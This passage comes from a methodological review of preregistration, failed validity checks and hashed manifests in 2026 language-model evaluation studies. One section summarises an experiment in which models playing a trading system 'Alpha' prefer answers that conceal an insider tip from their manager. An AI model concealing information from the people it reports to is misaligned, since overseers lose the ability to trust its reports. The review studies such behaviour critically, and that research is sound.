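| Wholly false panel, 12 models | −0.8 | −4.5 to +2.7 | Yes |
| False indicators, 7 models whose answers varied | +1.2 | −3.6 to +5.4 | No |
| False indicators, 7 models, 48 new events | +2.6 | −0.7 to +5.9 | No |
| False indicators, 3 Claude models | +11.1 | +4.2 to +18.1 | No |

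The body of the paper twice describes the 5-point margin as pre-specified, but in the appendix on preregistration Aggarwal writes that the margin was chosen after the estimate was known and should count as a descriptive convention. The appendix is more reliable on this point because it is more specific and discloses a weakness.

A margin of 4 points would have excluded the wholly false panel, while a margin of 6 would have admitted every comparison except the one for the Claude models. Aggarwal does not say whether the margin was chosen before the later data came in. If so, it was fixed in advance for the comparisons that use those data, but not for the one that prompted it.

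The intervals don't depend on the margin, and they are useful without it. Across the 12 models, the data are hard to reconcile with false indicators raising or lowering the answer rate by much more than 3 points. Readers can decide whether a difference of 3 or 5 points matters. Real panels raised the answer rate by 13.2 points over a sparser display, so a 5-point margin would dismiss differences more than a third as large. Aggarwal also warns against applying the pooled result to language models in general, since five of the 12 models never varied in whether they answered and the Claude models answered more often with false indicators than with real ones.

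### One rule with two readings

A registered rule can also have two readings. Both existed before the results, so choosing between them differs from inventing a new threshold. But authors who see the result of each reading before choosing can pick the result they prefer and still say they followed the plan.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* had this problem in an audit of 17 published claims. Compression makes a model smaller, usually by storing its weights less precisely, and developers often claim that the compressed model performs as well as the original. The audit asked whether each developer had tested enough items to support such a claim. For a margin *m*, the number required is

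items required = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²

Here *d* is the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right. The two constants correspond to one-sided tests at the 5% level and an 80% chance of passing if the models are truly equal. No source reported *d*, so the audit estimated it from public test results for similar pairs of models. For GPTQ, a compression method, the estimate was 0.130. At that value, a margin of 2 percentage points requires 2,010 items, but the GPTQ paper tested 1,838. The audit counts such a claim as below the planning threshold, meaning that the test was too small, not that the claim is false.

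The registered rule set the margin at 2 points, followed in brackets by "and at the claim's own margin when it states one". Its failing verdict was "underpowered for its own assertion". The author first applied 2 points to every claim and found 1 of 12 below the threshold.

The author then reread the rule and decided that each claim should have its own margin. Since no source had stated one, the author used the largest score difference each source reported between its compressed and original models. These differences were typically much smaller than 2 points, and halving the margin quadruples the required number of items. AWQ, another compression method, had been tested on 1,319 items. It needed 1,137 at a margin of 2 points, but about 50,500 at its reported difference of 0.30 points. The number of claims below the threshold rose from 1 to 5.

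A separate ruling then removed AWQ because the sentence that had brought it into the audit was about image captions. Captions receive graded scores, and the formula works only for answers that are right or wrong. The count fell to 4, and the author published that figure. Ten days later, an amendment signed on 31 July 2026 withdrew the second reading and restored the 2-point margin. This left 1 claim of 11, GPTQ, as in the first pass.

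The second reading contradicts the wording of the rule. A claim's own margin applied only "when it states one", and a full-text search of all 17 sources found none that did. A margin is a tolerance that someone sets without knowing the result, so a reported difference cannot serve as one. Treating the difference as a margin would also be absurd, because a developer would have needed more items the closer the compressed model came to the original, and infinitely many for an exact tie.

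Anyone could have made these objections without seeing the counts, so the withdrawal was a correction even though it came after publication. It also left the author with a less striking finding. The earlier move to the second reading had instead replaced a result with little to criticise with one that supported the paper's case for stricter reporting. The author may have made that choice in good faith, but a reader who saw only the published count of 4 could not have known that the first pass gave 1.

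### Separating the margin from the other rulings

Several rulings changed during the audit, and comparing only the published 4 with the final 1 of 11 would mix their effects.

| Stage | Margin | AWQ | Claims below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 2 points | Scored | 1 of 12 |
| Second reading | Largest difference each source reported | Scored | 5 |
| AWQ ruling | Largest difference each source reported | Set aside | 4 of 12 |
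| Amendment | 2 points | Set aside | 1 of 11 |

The paper gives a count of 5 but not the total it is out of. It lists four of the 17 claims as impossible to assess at that stage, which implies a total of 13. The paper's total for the first pass is 12, so that figure may already exclude AWQ.

The choice of margin raised the count from 1 to 5, and reversing that choice lowered it from 4 to 1. The AWQ ruling removed one claim from the count, but only under the reading the author later withdrew. With a 2-point margin, AWQ had enough items and would not have counted as below the threshold anyway.

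The change from 12 to 11 has a different cause. A later review found that the quotation recorded for one claim was not in its source, because someone had composed it from a table cell. The registered rule accepted only claims made in prose or in a table caption, so the author excluded the claim. It needed 742 items and rested on 28,659, so excluding it affected only the total.

The author also fixed the code that loaded the public results used to estimate *d*. It had ignored a registered instruction to try earlier test runs when the newest one was unusable, and it couldn't read some newer files. The fix increased usable comparisons from 1,155 to 1,707 but changed no verdict under either margin. The author recalculated both counts after the fix and before changing the margin, so readers can tell that the extra data did not cause the fall from 4 to 1.

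Even GPTQ's placement below the threshold rests on weak evidence. The verdict reverses if *d* is below 0.119 instead of 0.130, and 345 of the 792 comparisons behind the estimate are below 0.119. The author added this sensitivity analysis after seeing the results and labels it post hoc. GPTQ remains below the threshold under the registered rule, which used the median.

### How to settle an ambiguous rule

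Authors should first work out and report the verdict under every reading the registered wording allows. The ambiguity does no harm if the verdicts agree. In another unclear case from the compression audit, the rule was to look for claims containing words from a fixed list, but two model descriptions only placed the compressed and original scores side by side. The author kept both as claims in substance, applying the rule more loosely than when excluding the claim found only in a table cell. Dropping the two descriptions would have left 9 assessable claims instead of 11, with GPTQ still the only one below the threshold. The paper gives both counts, so readers who disagree with the author's choice can use the other count.

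Readers also need to find the readings that the authors rejected. According to one appendix to the audit, all of them are in the current data file, but according to another, the withdrawn ones are only in an older version. That version is still public, so readers can recover them, but the contradiction makes them harder to find than they should be.

When the verdicts differ, the authors should use the reading that text or code fixed before the results existed. They should consider the whole sentence, including any condition in it. In the audit, the words "when it states one" were enough to settle the reading. Frozen code can settle a point that the text leaves open, as long as there is no doubt about its date. The same project's experiment on compression methods needed a convention for counting exact ties in a resampling analysis. Its registration described the convention in words and named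 the version of the code that implemented it, so there was nothing left to decide later. Code written after the first results can't settle an ambiguity, because it records only what the authors chose once they knew those results.

Authors can misjudge which reading is more cautious, so choosing the cautious one is an unreliable shortcut. The compression audit used each source's largest reported difference because a smaller one would have required even more items. This looked generous to the developers but was far harsher than using the registered 2 points.

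If neither the text nor the code settles which reading is correct, and the readings give different verdicts, the verdict is undetermined. This applies to Fafuła's prediction about doubt in Gemma, which holds with one word list and fails with another, and to any verdict that depends on how Kwon defined "similar" in the code-review study. An undetermined verdict differs from the uninterpretable one that follows a failed validity check, because the measurements may be sound even though the registration does not establish what result the prediction required.

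Researchers can still claim what holds under every reading of a rule. In Fafuła's study, both abliterated models used fewer words for uncertainty and more concessions, and readers can accept that description without deciding which words express doubt. To test the prediction, Fafuła could fix one list of doubt words now and apply it to confessions from new weeks.

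## What to do when a validity check fails

A study that fails a validity check has no verdict, even when the study's rules are clear, because its numbers may not measure what the team registered. The judge may label answers unreliably, or the manipulation may not work, for example because the model never processes the line meant to change its behaviour. The run may also be incomplete, with most of the missing answers in one condition.

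Any of these faults can hide a real effect. Suppose the judge in the invented study gives the wrong label to a share *e* of answers at random, equally often in both directions and in both conditions. Then

observed difference = (1 − 2*e*) × true difference

If *e* is 0.2, a true rise of 7 points appears as 4.2 and falls below the 5-point threshold. If *e* is 0.5, the labels are random and the rise disappears. A manipulation that the model ignores also gives a difference of about zero, because the two conditions are then the same. Faults can also create effects, since a judge that sees the expert line might label answers more generously whenever the line is present.

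A null result is evidence that an effect is small or absent only if the study could have detected the effect. After a validity check fails, nobody knows whether the study could have done so.

### Three timeouts in the theory-translation study

*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* registered that it would judge validity before judging whether the results supported its hypotheses, so that the results could not affect how serious a fault seemed. Two models turned written theories into programs. Software then altered one input (stage H1) or two inputs together (stage H2) and measured how each program's outputs changed. Under the registered rule, each stage had to pass all 13 of its validity checks. H1 passed them all. H2 passed 12 but failed the check that every sample had run successfully on the first attempt, in a way the plan had not foreseen.

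Before each run, the software verified the study's stored timestamp files, with a limit of 30 seconds per file. Up to eight runs did this at once, and three H2 runs timed out. The author repeated those three runs, and all 320 samples were then complete. The repeats are very unlikely to have affected the results, because the timeouts came before the software had read any sample-specific data, the calculation gives the same output every time, and all 1,280 stored hashes matched.

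The author therefore reports H2 as a valid stage with the verdict "not supported". The state of the data justifies this, but the registration doesn't allow it, because its table of outcomes lists a breach of the single-attempt rule among the failures that make a run invalid and rule out any scientific conclusion. The author identifies the failed check with that entry, yet later states that every condition in the table held. It is sensible to separate checks on the data from checks on the history of the run, but the plan didn't do this, and the author introduced the distinction after a check had failed.

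The study's overall verdict does not depend on whether H2 is valid. H2 met only 12 of its 54 requirements for support, and the author had sealed H1's negative verdict before analysing H2, so the study as a whole could no longer succeed. H2's validity matters more for one comparison within it, the only one of 20 to survive correction for multiple tests (p = 0.00125). That comparison is a registered result that fell short of the full rule if H2 is valid, but a lead for another study if H2 is invalid. An author following the plan would report H2 as invalid, explain why the data appear intact, and add that the hypothesis would have been unsupported anyway.

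The author recommends that future plans include a limited retry policy for infrastructure failures, with hashes to verify the repeated runs. Under such a policy, three timeouts would not have threatened the verdict.

### Four responses to a failed check

| Response | Evidence it needs | Claim it leaves available |
|---|---|---|
| Accept that the result is uninterpretable | The registered check and its outcome | No verdict on the hypothesis, though the failure may be informative about the instrument |
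| Repair the instrument and collect again | A repair fixed before the new data exist, and a count of every attempt | The registered claim, based on the new data alone |
| Show that the check was miscomputed and recompute it | An error anyone can demonstrate, and an unchanged threshold | The registered claim on the original data, with the change disclosed |
| Waive or loosen the check | A reason that does not depend on the main result | A description of the data, with the registered verdict still uninterpretable |

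Recomputing a validity check is a correction like any other. The invented team did this when it fixed its script and recalculated kappa. A team could also recompute a check that stopped a run because the manifest listed the wrong number of files, when nothing was wrong with the files themselves.

A team that collects data again after a failed check needs to count its attempts, because a poor instrument can pass by chance. Suppose a scoring rule is right 80% of the time and must get at least 27 of 30 sampled cases right to pass. It has a 12% chance of passing. If the team draws a new sample after each failure, the chance of passing within three tries is 32%, even though the rule has not improved.

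A team that waives a check loses the protection the check would have given, even if there are no main results yet, so it has to narrow its claims to match.

### A payoff the models may not have understood

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested what makes language models conceal information. In one experiment, two models played Alpha, a trading system that had traded on a confidential tip. A manager asked whether Alpha had received non-public information. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model preferred the concealing answer to the truthful one from the probabilities it assigned to them.

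The U2 test used two rules: under one, Alpha would lose its gains if it named the source of the tip, and under the other, it would lose them if it left the source out. If the models concealed the source more when concealment was profitable, that would suggest they did so for profit.

This interpretation assumes that the models understood the rule, so Shkolnikov included a representation check, asking them directly whether the position would lose its gains if they named the source. Their answers fell below the required standard in both payoff conditions. A model that has misread the rule can't respond to it, so similar levels of concealment in the two conditions would not show that the model was indifferent to profit.

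Shkolnikov's original procedure suppressed the U2 result when the check failed. The revised procedure calculates and reports it but does not interpret it as evidence about payoffs. Reporting the result is better because readers can see what the failed check ruled out. The original claim is still unsupported, and the appendix on deviations still lists U2 as uninterpretable. A preregistered rerun used 24 scenarios instead of five, which makes the estimate more precise, but it kept the same prompts, so it could not fix a failure caused by an unclear rule.

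Shkolnikov also corrected the rule for judging manipulation checks in all the experiments. The checks now use the observed pass rate, reported with its interval. According to the appendix, this did not change the main interpretation of the trading experiment. The appendix does not state the earlier rule. If that rule required the lower end of the interval to reach the threshold, the new one is easier to pass, and readers would need to know whether each check passed under each rule.

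A failed check affects every comparison that uses the same conditions. In another test, Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise quarterly returns. With positively worded questions, this raised concealment by 12 percentage points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment preserved the gains, and by 3 and 4 points when it forfeited them. Shkolnikov labels the comparison exploratory because the payoff checks had failed, but still concludes that the effect did not follow the stated objective. The results can't establish this if the models misunderstood which answer was profitable.

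The study can support a narrower claim. With the payoff held neutral, the models preferred concealment more when Amy did not already know about the tip, by an average of 33 points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up experiment to test whether the models were responding to what their report could make Amy believe. When the first run failed its manipulation checks, Shkolnikov recorded the failure, revised the instrument, disclosed the amendments and collected new data.

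The second run had a smaller failure. The models did not treat the condition in which Amy held partial evidence as the intended middle level, so the study can't show whether concealment falls steadily as she knows more. The results still support the claim that Amy's knowledge affects the models' preference, but the follow-up did not identify why. The public repository describes each failed collection but leaves out its records, so other researchers can't check what went wrong.

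### When the failed check becomes the finding

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to test whether a language model can predict from a partly finished solution whether the final answer will be right. They never did, because two versions of their judge failed preregistered reliability checks.

The first judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. Zhu and Zhang then repeated the requests and compared the old and new rankings. The check required a median correlation of at least 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but the result was 0.40. The probabilities had changed by a median of only 0.007. In 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all correct or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The smallest gap between two solutions' probabilities was typically less than a billionth,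 and tiny changes were enough to reorder them.

The second judge ranked ten candidates. Zhu and Zhang re-sent byte-identical copies of 100 of its requests at least 24 hours later. The registered criterion was a replay agreement of 0.99, so at least 99 of the 100 replays had to return exactly the same ranking, but only 78 did. Every request had received a valid response, and the recorded model name and other details had not changed.

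Either of two looser measures would have made the judge look reliable. The top candidate stayed the same in 95 of the 100 replays, and 98.6% of candidate pairs kept their order. The plan prohibited switching to either measure, and Zhu and Zhang kept all 22 changed rankings in the count. Their original question remains unanswered, but by accepting the failure they gained a well-supported finding that identical requests to the same named model can return different rankings even when the records show no fault.

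The failed check did not reveal the cause. Zhu and Zhang first attributed the second failure to an overnight change in the provider's system, but a separately preregistered follow-up contradicted this. Median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Across four providers, the medians ranged from 74% to 88%. Zhu and Zhang also tested a model on a private server, using software designed to prevent this kind of variation. Agreement there reached 98.7% when the server was quiet and 89% when it was busy, leaving out malformed replies.

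None of these arrangements reached the required 99%. Zhu and Zhang had set that threshold without first measuring how often such a judge repeats its rankings. It was also strict for a sample of 100. Even a judge that repeats 99% of its rankings in the long run would pass only about 74% of the time, because chance would often produce two or more changes. They now advise researchers to run a pilot, simulate how often good and bad instruments would pass, and only then freeze the threshold. They made nearly 53,000 attempts, but a pilot of about 1,000 requests would have exposed the problem.

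To answer their original question, Zhu and Zhang could redesign the judge to combine nine rankings into one. Their simulation suggests that two such combined rankings would match exactly 99.9% of the time. The redesigned judge would be a new instrument, so they would have to register it and collect new data.

### A search rule changed after its control failed

The European Union publishes corrections to errors in its laws. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for 2,082 corrected passages in a legal dataset used to train language models, and found that 1,989 (95.5%) still contained the original error. This figure depends on a search rule that distinguishes the erroneous wording from the corrected wording. Gracia tested such rules on randomly drawn cases, usually requiring 27 correct out of 30, but this rule got only 24. After reading the cases,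 Gracia lengthened the rule and tested it again, and it got 30 out of 30.

The second test used a new sample. The longer rule was based partly on the original 30 cases, so a perfect score on them would have been weak evidence of its accuracy. If the longer rule had still been right only 80% of the time, it would have had about a 0.12% chance of getting all 30 new cases right. At 90% accuracy, the chance would have been 4%. The repair therefore almost certainly improved the rule, which is probably now right more than 90% of the time.

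Gracia normally hashed and timestamped each plan before running it. The repair would be more convincing if Gracia had done the same for the new rule, because readers have only the study's own account that the rule was final before the new test. The published interval, 94.6% to 96.3%, also leaves out any remaining error in the rule. If one in ten of the 1,989 matches were wrong, the true share would be about 86%. Most of the errors would still be uncorrected, but the estimate would be far less precise than the interval implies.

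In another failed control, Gracia's rule for finding retracted papers in a scientific corpus was correct in only 25 of 30 cases. Instead of changing the rule, Gracia measured its error on 150 new cases, of which 145 were correct. Multiplying the 12,651 matches by 145/150 gives about 12,229 retracted papers, with an interval of 11,694 to 12,470 that includes the uncertainty about the rule. This approach suits a count because the team can subtract the expected number of false matches. However, if both tests measured the same thing, chance would produce a gap this large between their results only about 1% of the time, and the paper does not explain the gap.

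Gracia made narrower claims after other checks failed. An estimate of how often web pages repeat corrected errors failed its control twice. Gracia then searched for individual copies and confirmed them one by one, which gave a minimum of 124 corrections out of 1,764 but no overall rate. A study of how later papers cite retracted ones confirmed 24 of 32 citations, short of the required 28. Gracia reports those 24 as individual cases and does not generalise from them.

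### Checks before the main collection

A failed check does the least harm if the team discovers it before the main data collection. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* built its checks around this idea after earlier versions of the project had gone wrong. One version used measures that could not have detected the effects being studied. Another ran six models when the design specified two, and nobody had signed its registration. A proposed rehearsal generated artificial output lengths that already matched the expected result, and the analysis script would have read them as real data.

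The main run of the final study could not start unless the list of models matched a locked file and someone had signed the registration at least 24 hours earlier. Pilot runs checked the tasks' difficulty and set the number of repetitions according to how much a model's answers varied.

The difficulty check failed because both models solved nearly all the tasks. The authors concluded that only artificially tricky tasks would bring the pass rate into the planned range. Before the main run, they signed an amendment removing correctness from the main outcomes. They waived a check, but the main results could not have influenced that decision.

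The failed check made the study a poor test of whether a persona improves performance, because the two models already passed 92% and 97% of the tests without one. The study could still detect harm. When the prompt described Claude Opus as a research librarian, its score fell from 92% to 67%, partly because 12 of its 60 answers contained no code.

### Faults behind a passed check

Looking for errors only after a disappointing result distorts validity checks as well as main results. Suppose that half of 1,000 studies have a sound scorer and half an unsound one, and that a coding error reverses the outcome of the check in one study out of ten. Teams that investigate only failed checks will correct the error in the 50 sound studies that failed by mistake, but miss it in the 50 unsound studies that passed by mistake. Those 50 make up 9% of the 550 studies that now pass, compared with 10% if no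 checks had been investigated. Investigating every check would remove all 50 from the studies that pass.

Some checks in these studies passed despite a fault or without testing for one. In one of Zhu and Zhang's follow-ups, 100 requests produced no usable rankings because a required setting never reached the provider. A safeguard should have stopped the run, but it let through any input it couldn't interpret. Zhu and Zhang now recommend that a safeguard block any input it can't interpret. A team can test this before the run by giving the safeguard a malformed request.

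An audit of *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* after the run found that the prompt for one of its 12 tasks revealed what the hidden tests checked. Earlier checks had missed this. Every condition received the same prompt, so the comparison between personas was still fair. But in an exploratory reanalysis of output length, leaving out that task raised the p-value for a difference between the models from 0.007 to 0.019, above the study's threshold of 0.008.

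A check may also pass because it compares two sources that share errors. Gracia used one AI model, Claude, both to make the readings and to check them in separate sessions. Two readings can agree because both are right or because the model makes the same mistake each time. A law student reviewed the legal examples and a few model answers, but no person reviewed the other cases, which Gracia calls the main limit of the study. Having people read a random sample, including cases on which the AI readings agreed, would help show which explanation is right.

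The 13 checks in the theory-translation study mostly confirmed that the run had followed its procedure. None showed that the measurement could detect an effect of the expected size, and the author ran no test with a known effect. Two of the 27 criteria for support did test the measurement. They required that the two models' programs could be matched with each other reliably enough for a meaningful comparison. Both criteria failed in every analysis, but because the plan had classed them as criteria for support, their failure counted against the hypothesis instead of making the result uninterpretable. H1 passed every validity check, yet poor measurement may still partly explain its null result. A registration should therefore class a requirement as a validity check if failing it would make a null result uninterpretable.

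## What frozen files and hashed manifests can prove

When a team corrects its scorer, readers can check whether it changed anything else if the team froze its files and recorded a *hash* of each one. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, usually with SHA-256, which produces 64 characters. Anyone with a copy of the file can recompute its hash and compare it with the recorded one. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is strong evidence that the two copies are identical, byte for byte.

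### Freezing and rerunning the invented study

Before its run, the invented team would save its plan, both versions of the 400 questions, the judge's instructions, the script that reduces three labels to two, and the analysis script. It would also record the exact names and settings of the model under study and the judge. If the team holds a model's weights, it can hash them too, but it can identify a hosted model only by name, which is weaker evidence.

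The team then writes a *manifest*, which lists the files, their hashes and the number of answers the team expects (800). If someone altered a listed file, its hash would no longer match the manifest, and if they altered the manifest to fit, the manifest's own hash would change. The team therefore needs a dated outside record of only the manifest's hash, which it can get by depositing that hash with a public registry, an archive or a timestamping service.

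During the run, the team stores every request exactly as sent and every response exactly as returned, including empty ones. Software adds instructions and formatting to each question before the model receives it, and errors can enter at that stage, as they did with Fafuła's faulty template, so hashing the question file isn't enough. When the run ends, the team makes a second manifest covering the responses and the judge's labels, and gets an outside timestamp for it before computing any results.

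A later rerun can't replace the stored responses. *What Does a Harness Repair?* ran the same requests through the same model and software on two kinds of graphics card, and more than half of the outputs differed somewhere in their text. The nine recomputed verdicts stayed the same. Different hashes from a rerun are therefore not evidence of tampering.

Suppose the team now finds that its script miscounts "partly agrees". It describes the fault in a dated amendment, saves the repaired script as a new file and leaves the originals alone. Then it runs both scripts on the stored labels. The old script should reproduce the original rise of 4 points, and the repaired one gives 7. If the labels match the second manifest in both runs, the data did not change. The scripts differ in only one line, so readers know that this line accounts for the whole difference. If the old script no longer gives 4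 points, something else has changed, such as a software library, and the team has to find it before it can describe the effect of the repair.

The judge's labels need the same protection as the answers. If the team asked the judge to label everything again, some labels might change for reasons unrelated to the script, and readers could not tell how much of any change in the results came from the script.

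Some measurements depend on outside sources that change. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) studied how often language models recommend software packages that do not exist. Attackers can register these names and upload malware under them. For earlier versions of the paper, Churilov checked 199,840 stored model outputs against package lists from 2025. For the new version, he checked the names against the live registries, and the number of invented names that all five models produced fell from 127 to 104.

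A registry's responses may change over time, so Churilov stored each one in an append-only log with a timestamp and a hash of its contents. Readers can use the log to trace each reclassified name to the response behind it. They also need the reason for each change, because additions and removals partly cancel in the total. Of the original 127 names, 26 belonged to correct code that imported a real package under a different name. Removing those leaves 101, so other changes must have added at least three names.

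### Four claims that need different evidence

Published hashes can seem to prove much more than they do. They may lead a reader to believe four things about a frozen plan, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unaltered | Its hash matches the recorded one | When the team made the file, and whether it is correct |
| The file existed by a given date | An outside party recorded the hash on that date | Whether the team recorded other plans too |
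| The file preceded the results | The outside date, and evidence that the results could not have existed before it | Whether the team had run an earlier version of the study |
| Nobody had seen the results | Access records, if there are any, and the team's account | Most of it |

A file can match its hash and still contain mistakes. In the third study of *What Does a Harness Repair?*, software searched for better instructions for a model, and the plan defined a warning flag for searches that accepted no new proposal. The frozen code raised the flag whenever a search ended by selecting its starting instructions, even if it had accepted proposals along the way. As a result, the code flagged four of 16 searches, but under the written definition it should have flagged none. Both the definition and the code were frozen, and hashing them could not reveal that they disagreed. No verdict used the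 flag, and the paper reports both counts.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested whether 23 models drift from their usual assistant manner after long coding sessions. They published the hashes of 15 preregistration documents and state that these "establish document integrity". Their evidence that each plan preceded its data is the date in the document's header. Thirteen documents carry lock dates between 23 and 29 April 2026, and the other two are dated drafts awaiting signature. Because the header is part of the file, the hash would reveal a later edit to the date, but it can't show that the date was true when someone typed it. Printing the hashes in the paper proves only that the documents existed by the time it appeared, which was after the results were in.

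A failed match shows that a document changed, but not whether someone hid a name or rewrote a hypothesis. Ding and colleagues replaced the author line with a placeholder in the review copies of six of these documents, so those six no longer match their hashes, while the other nine do. To check that nothing else changed, readers need the originals, which Ding and colleagues include in the public release. Keeping names in a separate file before hashing would avoid the problem.

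An outside timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was the team's only plan. The invented team could privately timestamp three plans, with thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 points, and later reveal whichever one its result passed. Each plan would have a genuine date and a matching hash. The team's false-positive rate would be that of the 3-point threshold, even if it revealed a stricter plan. A registry that publishes all of a team's registrations makes this harder to hide, although the team could still use several registries or accounts.

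Showing that a plan preceded the results requires a latest possible date for the plan and an earliest possible date for the outputs. A timestamp on the plan gives the former. A timestamp on the outputs shows only that they existed by that time, so they could still be older than the plan. A provider's log of requests can establish their earliest date. So can the release date of a model that came out after registration, as in the proposal by Thomas and colleagues, because nobody outside the provider could have collected its answers before then.

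The plan of November 2026 could precede only the new registry checks, because the model outputs that Churilov analysed dated from April 2026 and earlier versions of the paper had already reported findings from them. It is therefore best read as a plan for remeasuring known outputs, written while the corrected rates were still unknown.

A frozen file or hashed manifest cannot prove that no one looked at the data beforehand. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) studies models that predict how a system responds to actions, such as how cells respond to pulses of light. The final test on cells was registered before the team obtained the data, which came from a microscope field that "no one involved had opened". Because the study uses published datasets, a reader cannot tell whether a researcher had already downloaded and opened the file. The statement may well be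 true, but readers have only the team's word for it. A team that wants stronger evidence can leave the data with someone outside the study, who releases it only after receiving the frozen plan and records the transfer.

### Public registries and private repositories

Many teams keep their plans in Git, software that records successive versions of a set of files. Each saved version, called a commit, contains the hash of the one before it, so nobody can alter an early commit without changing the identifiers of all the later ones. The dates are much less secure, because the computer that makes a commit supplies the date, and the computer's owner can set it to anything.

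Churilov committed the plan to a private repository on 7 November 2026 and began the live checks at 11:44 UTC the same day. Readers can use the published files to confirm that the plan matches its recorded hash, but not that it came before the checks, because the repository was local and, as Churilov acknowledges, the commit times are self-attested. Readers also can't confirm the timing given in the log of 20 deviations, which lists 13 before the first check, six after it but before Churilov had seen any result by group, and one after the analysis.

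A public registry assigns the date itself. *What Does a Harness Repair?* registered its fourth study on the Open Science Framework, the registry run by the Center for Open Science, at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026. The matching commit was frozen four minutes later, and the study finished on 7 November. The registration stayed private until the paper was posted, but that doesn't weaken its date, because the registry records when it receives a plan.

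Uploading a repository to a public website gives partial evidence of timing. The website records when the files arrived, but the commit dates that readers see still come from the author. An independent archive can provide an outside date by saving its own copy. Even a late copy shows what the whole history contained on that day, though it can't confirm the dates inside it.

### An expected count of 1,224

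Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, used both a public repository and an outside archive, then had to correct the manifest after seeing results. The study trained 60 small systems to carry out chains of arithmetic operations. Each system called the same language model four times, passing a learned message from one call to the next. In some systems, each call could read only its own part of the instructions. Those systems had a median advantage of about 85 percentage points on combinations that were not in their training.

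Marincat recorded SHA-256 hashes of 38 files, including the code, thresholds and decision rules. Software Heritage, an independent archive of source code, saved a copy on 11 September 2026. Marincat then drew the random seed that generated the arithmetic problems. The archive's date is independent, but the time of the draw is known only from Marincat's own account. Readers could have confirmed the order if the seed had come from a random number that someone else published after the archive saved its copy.

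Before training, Marincat also archived a manifest of expected file hashes and test sizes. One test covered single operations, and the frozen specification determined its size:

12 operations × 3 positions × 17 starting values × 4 sets of wording = 2,448 cases

The formula that filled in the manifest still used the older figure of two sets of wording, which gave an expected count of 1,224. When Marincat tried to compile the results, the software found that the actual count didn't match and stopped before computing any verdict.

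Marincat changed the expected count to 2,448 in the two fields where it appeared. The original manifest is preserved byte for byte, and an automated comparison confirmed that no other field had changed. The scoring program and the 60 stored result records also stayed the same. Marincat traced the wrong number through the software and found it only in the consistency check and the program that validated the manifest. The software did not use it to train the systems, select test cases or calculate scores.

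A reader can therefore work out the right count from a specification archived before the problems existed, without knowing how any system performed. Only one count matches that specification, and using it could not make any result better or worse. The correction is as clear as the repair of the invented script, although that repair did change scores.

Marincat nevertheless describes the change as "pre-verdict but not outcome-blind". The verdict program had not run, but Marincat had already inspected summaries of each system's accuracy, so the correction was not blind even though the right count did not depend on the results. The plan was to start the main evaluation after all 60 systems had finished training, but the software evaluated each system as soon as it finished, so 59 of the 60 evaluations ran before the last system was ready.

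The early evaluations are a larger concern than the count because a researcher who sees results during training could restart a disappointing run and keep the better attempt. Marincat reports rerunning only after logged infrastructure failures. The training settings would also have limited any benefit from restarting, because they were meant to make a repeated run give the same result. However, the one comparison between two machines that tested this covered only the first three of 20,000 training steps. Marincat did not keep the records of the checks on each rented machine, and hashes of the final files can't replace them.

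The timing of the correction shows why an amendment should leave earlier notes in place. According to the commit times, the manifest was corrected at 19:58:03 and the verdict program started at 19:58:36, 33 seconds later. But Marincat's first note gave the approximate time of the correction as just after 20:00, which would have put it after the verdict program started. Marincat kept that note and added a second one explaining the discrepancy. If Marincat had quietly edited the first note, a reader who found an old copy would have had good reason to be suspicious. The commit times came from the author's computer, so they support the order of events but don't prove it.

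Marincat also asked an AI model to review the correction, and it approved the change based on the facts Marincat had submitted. The review assessed the argument but did not independently check that the events happened as described. Each system in the study used a small model with half a billion parameters and chose among 17 labels instead of writing free text, so the finding about restricted instructions may not carry over to deployed chat models. The manifest problem could arise in any study that checks its files against expected counts.

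### Stopping when a file is missing

A manifest protects a study best when software checks it automatically. *What Does a Harness Repair?* *pinned* its files, fixing in advance the exact versions the analysis would use. In its second study, one pinned file listed test items to leave out of every analysis because someone could have recovered their reference answers from an earlier upload. The file was missing from the rented machine, so the software stopped before reading any results. The authors copied the file over, checked its hash and repeated the step.

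The hash lets readers confirm that the team restored the planned list rather than writing a new one after the run. If the software had continued without the file, it might have included the compromised items with no visible sign of a problem. The same protection is useful for a scorer. If the script stops when the scorer is an unexpected version, the team has to record the change before it sees a new result.

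The study's rules also prohibited software changes that altered the requests, their order, how answers were read or how they were scored. For any change, the researchers had to write a note and do a dry run that reproduced the recorded hashes of the requests. A team that follows such rules can fix a crash without gaining a chance to adjust the measurement.

Its fourth study did not follow its registration, which required the authors to hash the final text of every request and log the hashes before collecting the first replication results. Instead, the software prepared each batch of requests just before sending it and saved the text and hashes on the machine. The authors committed none of the hash lists in advance. They disclosed this beforehand as a procedural difference and did not count it as a deviation.

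After the authors had read the results, an AI reviewer pointed out that under the study's own rules, any departure from a registered procedure was a deviation, and any deviation made every claim descriptive. The authors accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers matched the original report, and only the labels changed. Five of the 12 claims had met their criteria under the original labels, but the authors no longer rely on those labels.

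The saved hashes can show that the stored requests are intact, but they don't provide an independent date showing that the authors fixed the requests before replication began. The missing commitment doesn't suggest that the requests were wrong. The authors were still right to downgrade every claim, though this may seem severe for such a fault, because the registered rule required it and they would otherwise have relaxed the rule after learning that five claims had passed. The matching numbers also let readers separate the rule's effect from the measurements, which they can still examine as descriptive results.

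### Restoring an agent and rewriting its analysis

Repeating part of a study in which a model acts as an agent requires the saved state of its environment as well as the stored requests and responses, because the agent also changes files and databases. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) saved both the agent's history and the state of its environment partway through a task. They could then edit the history and let another model continue from the same point.

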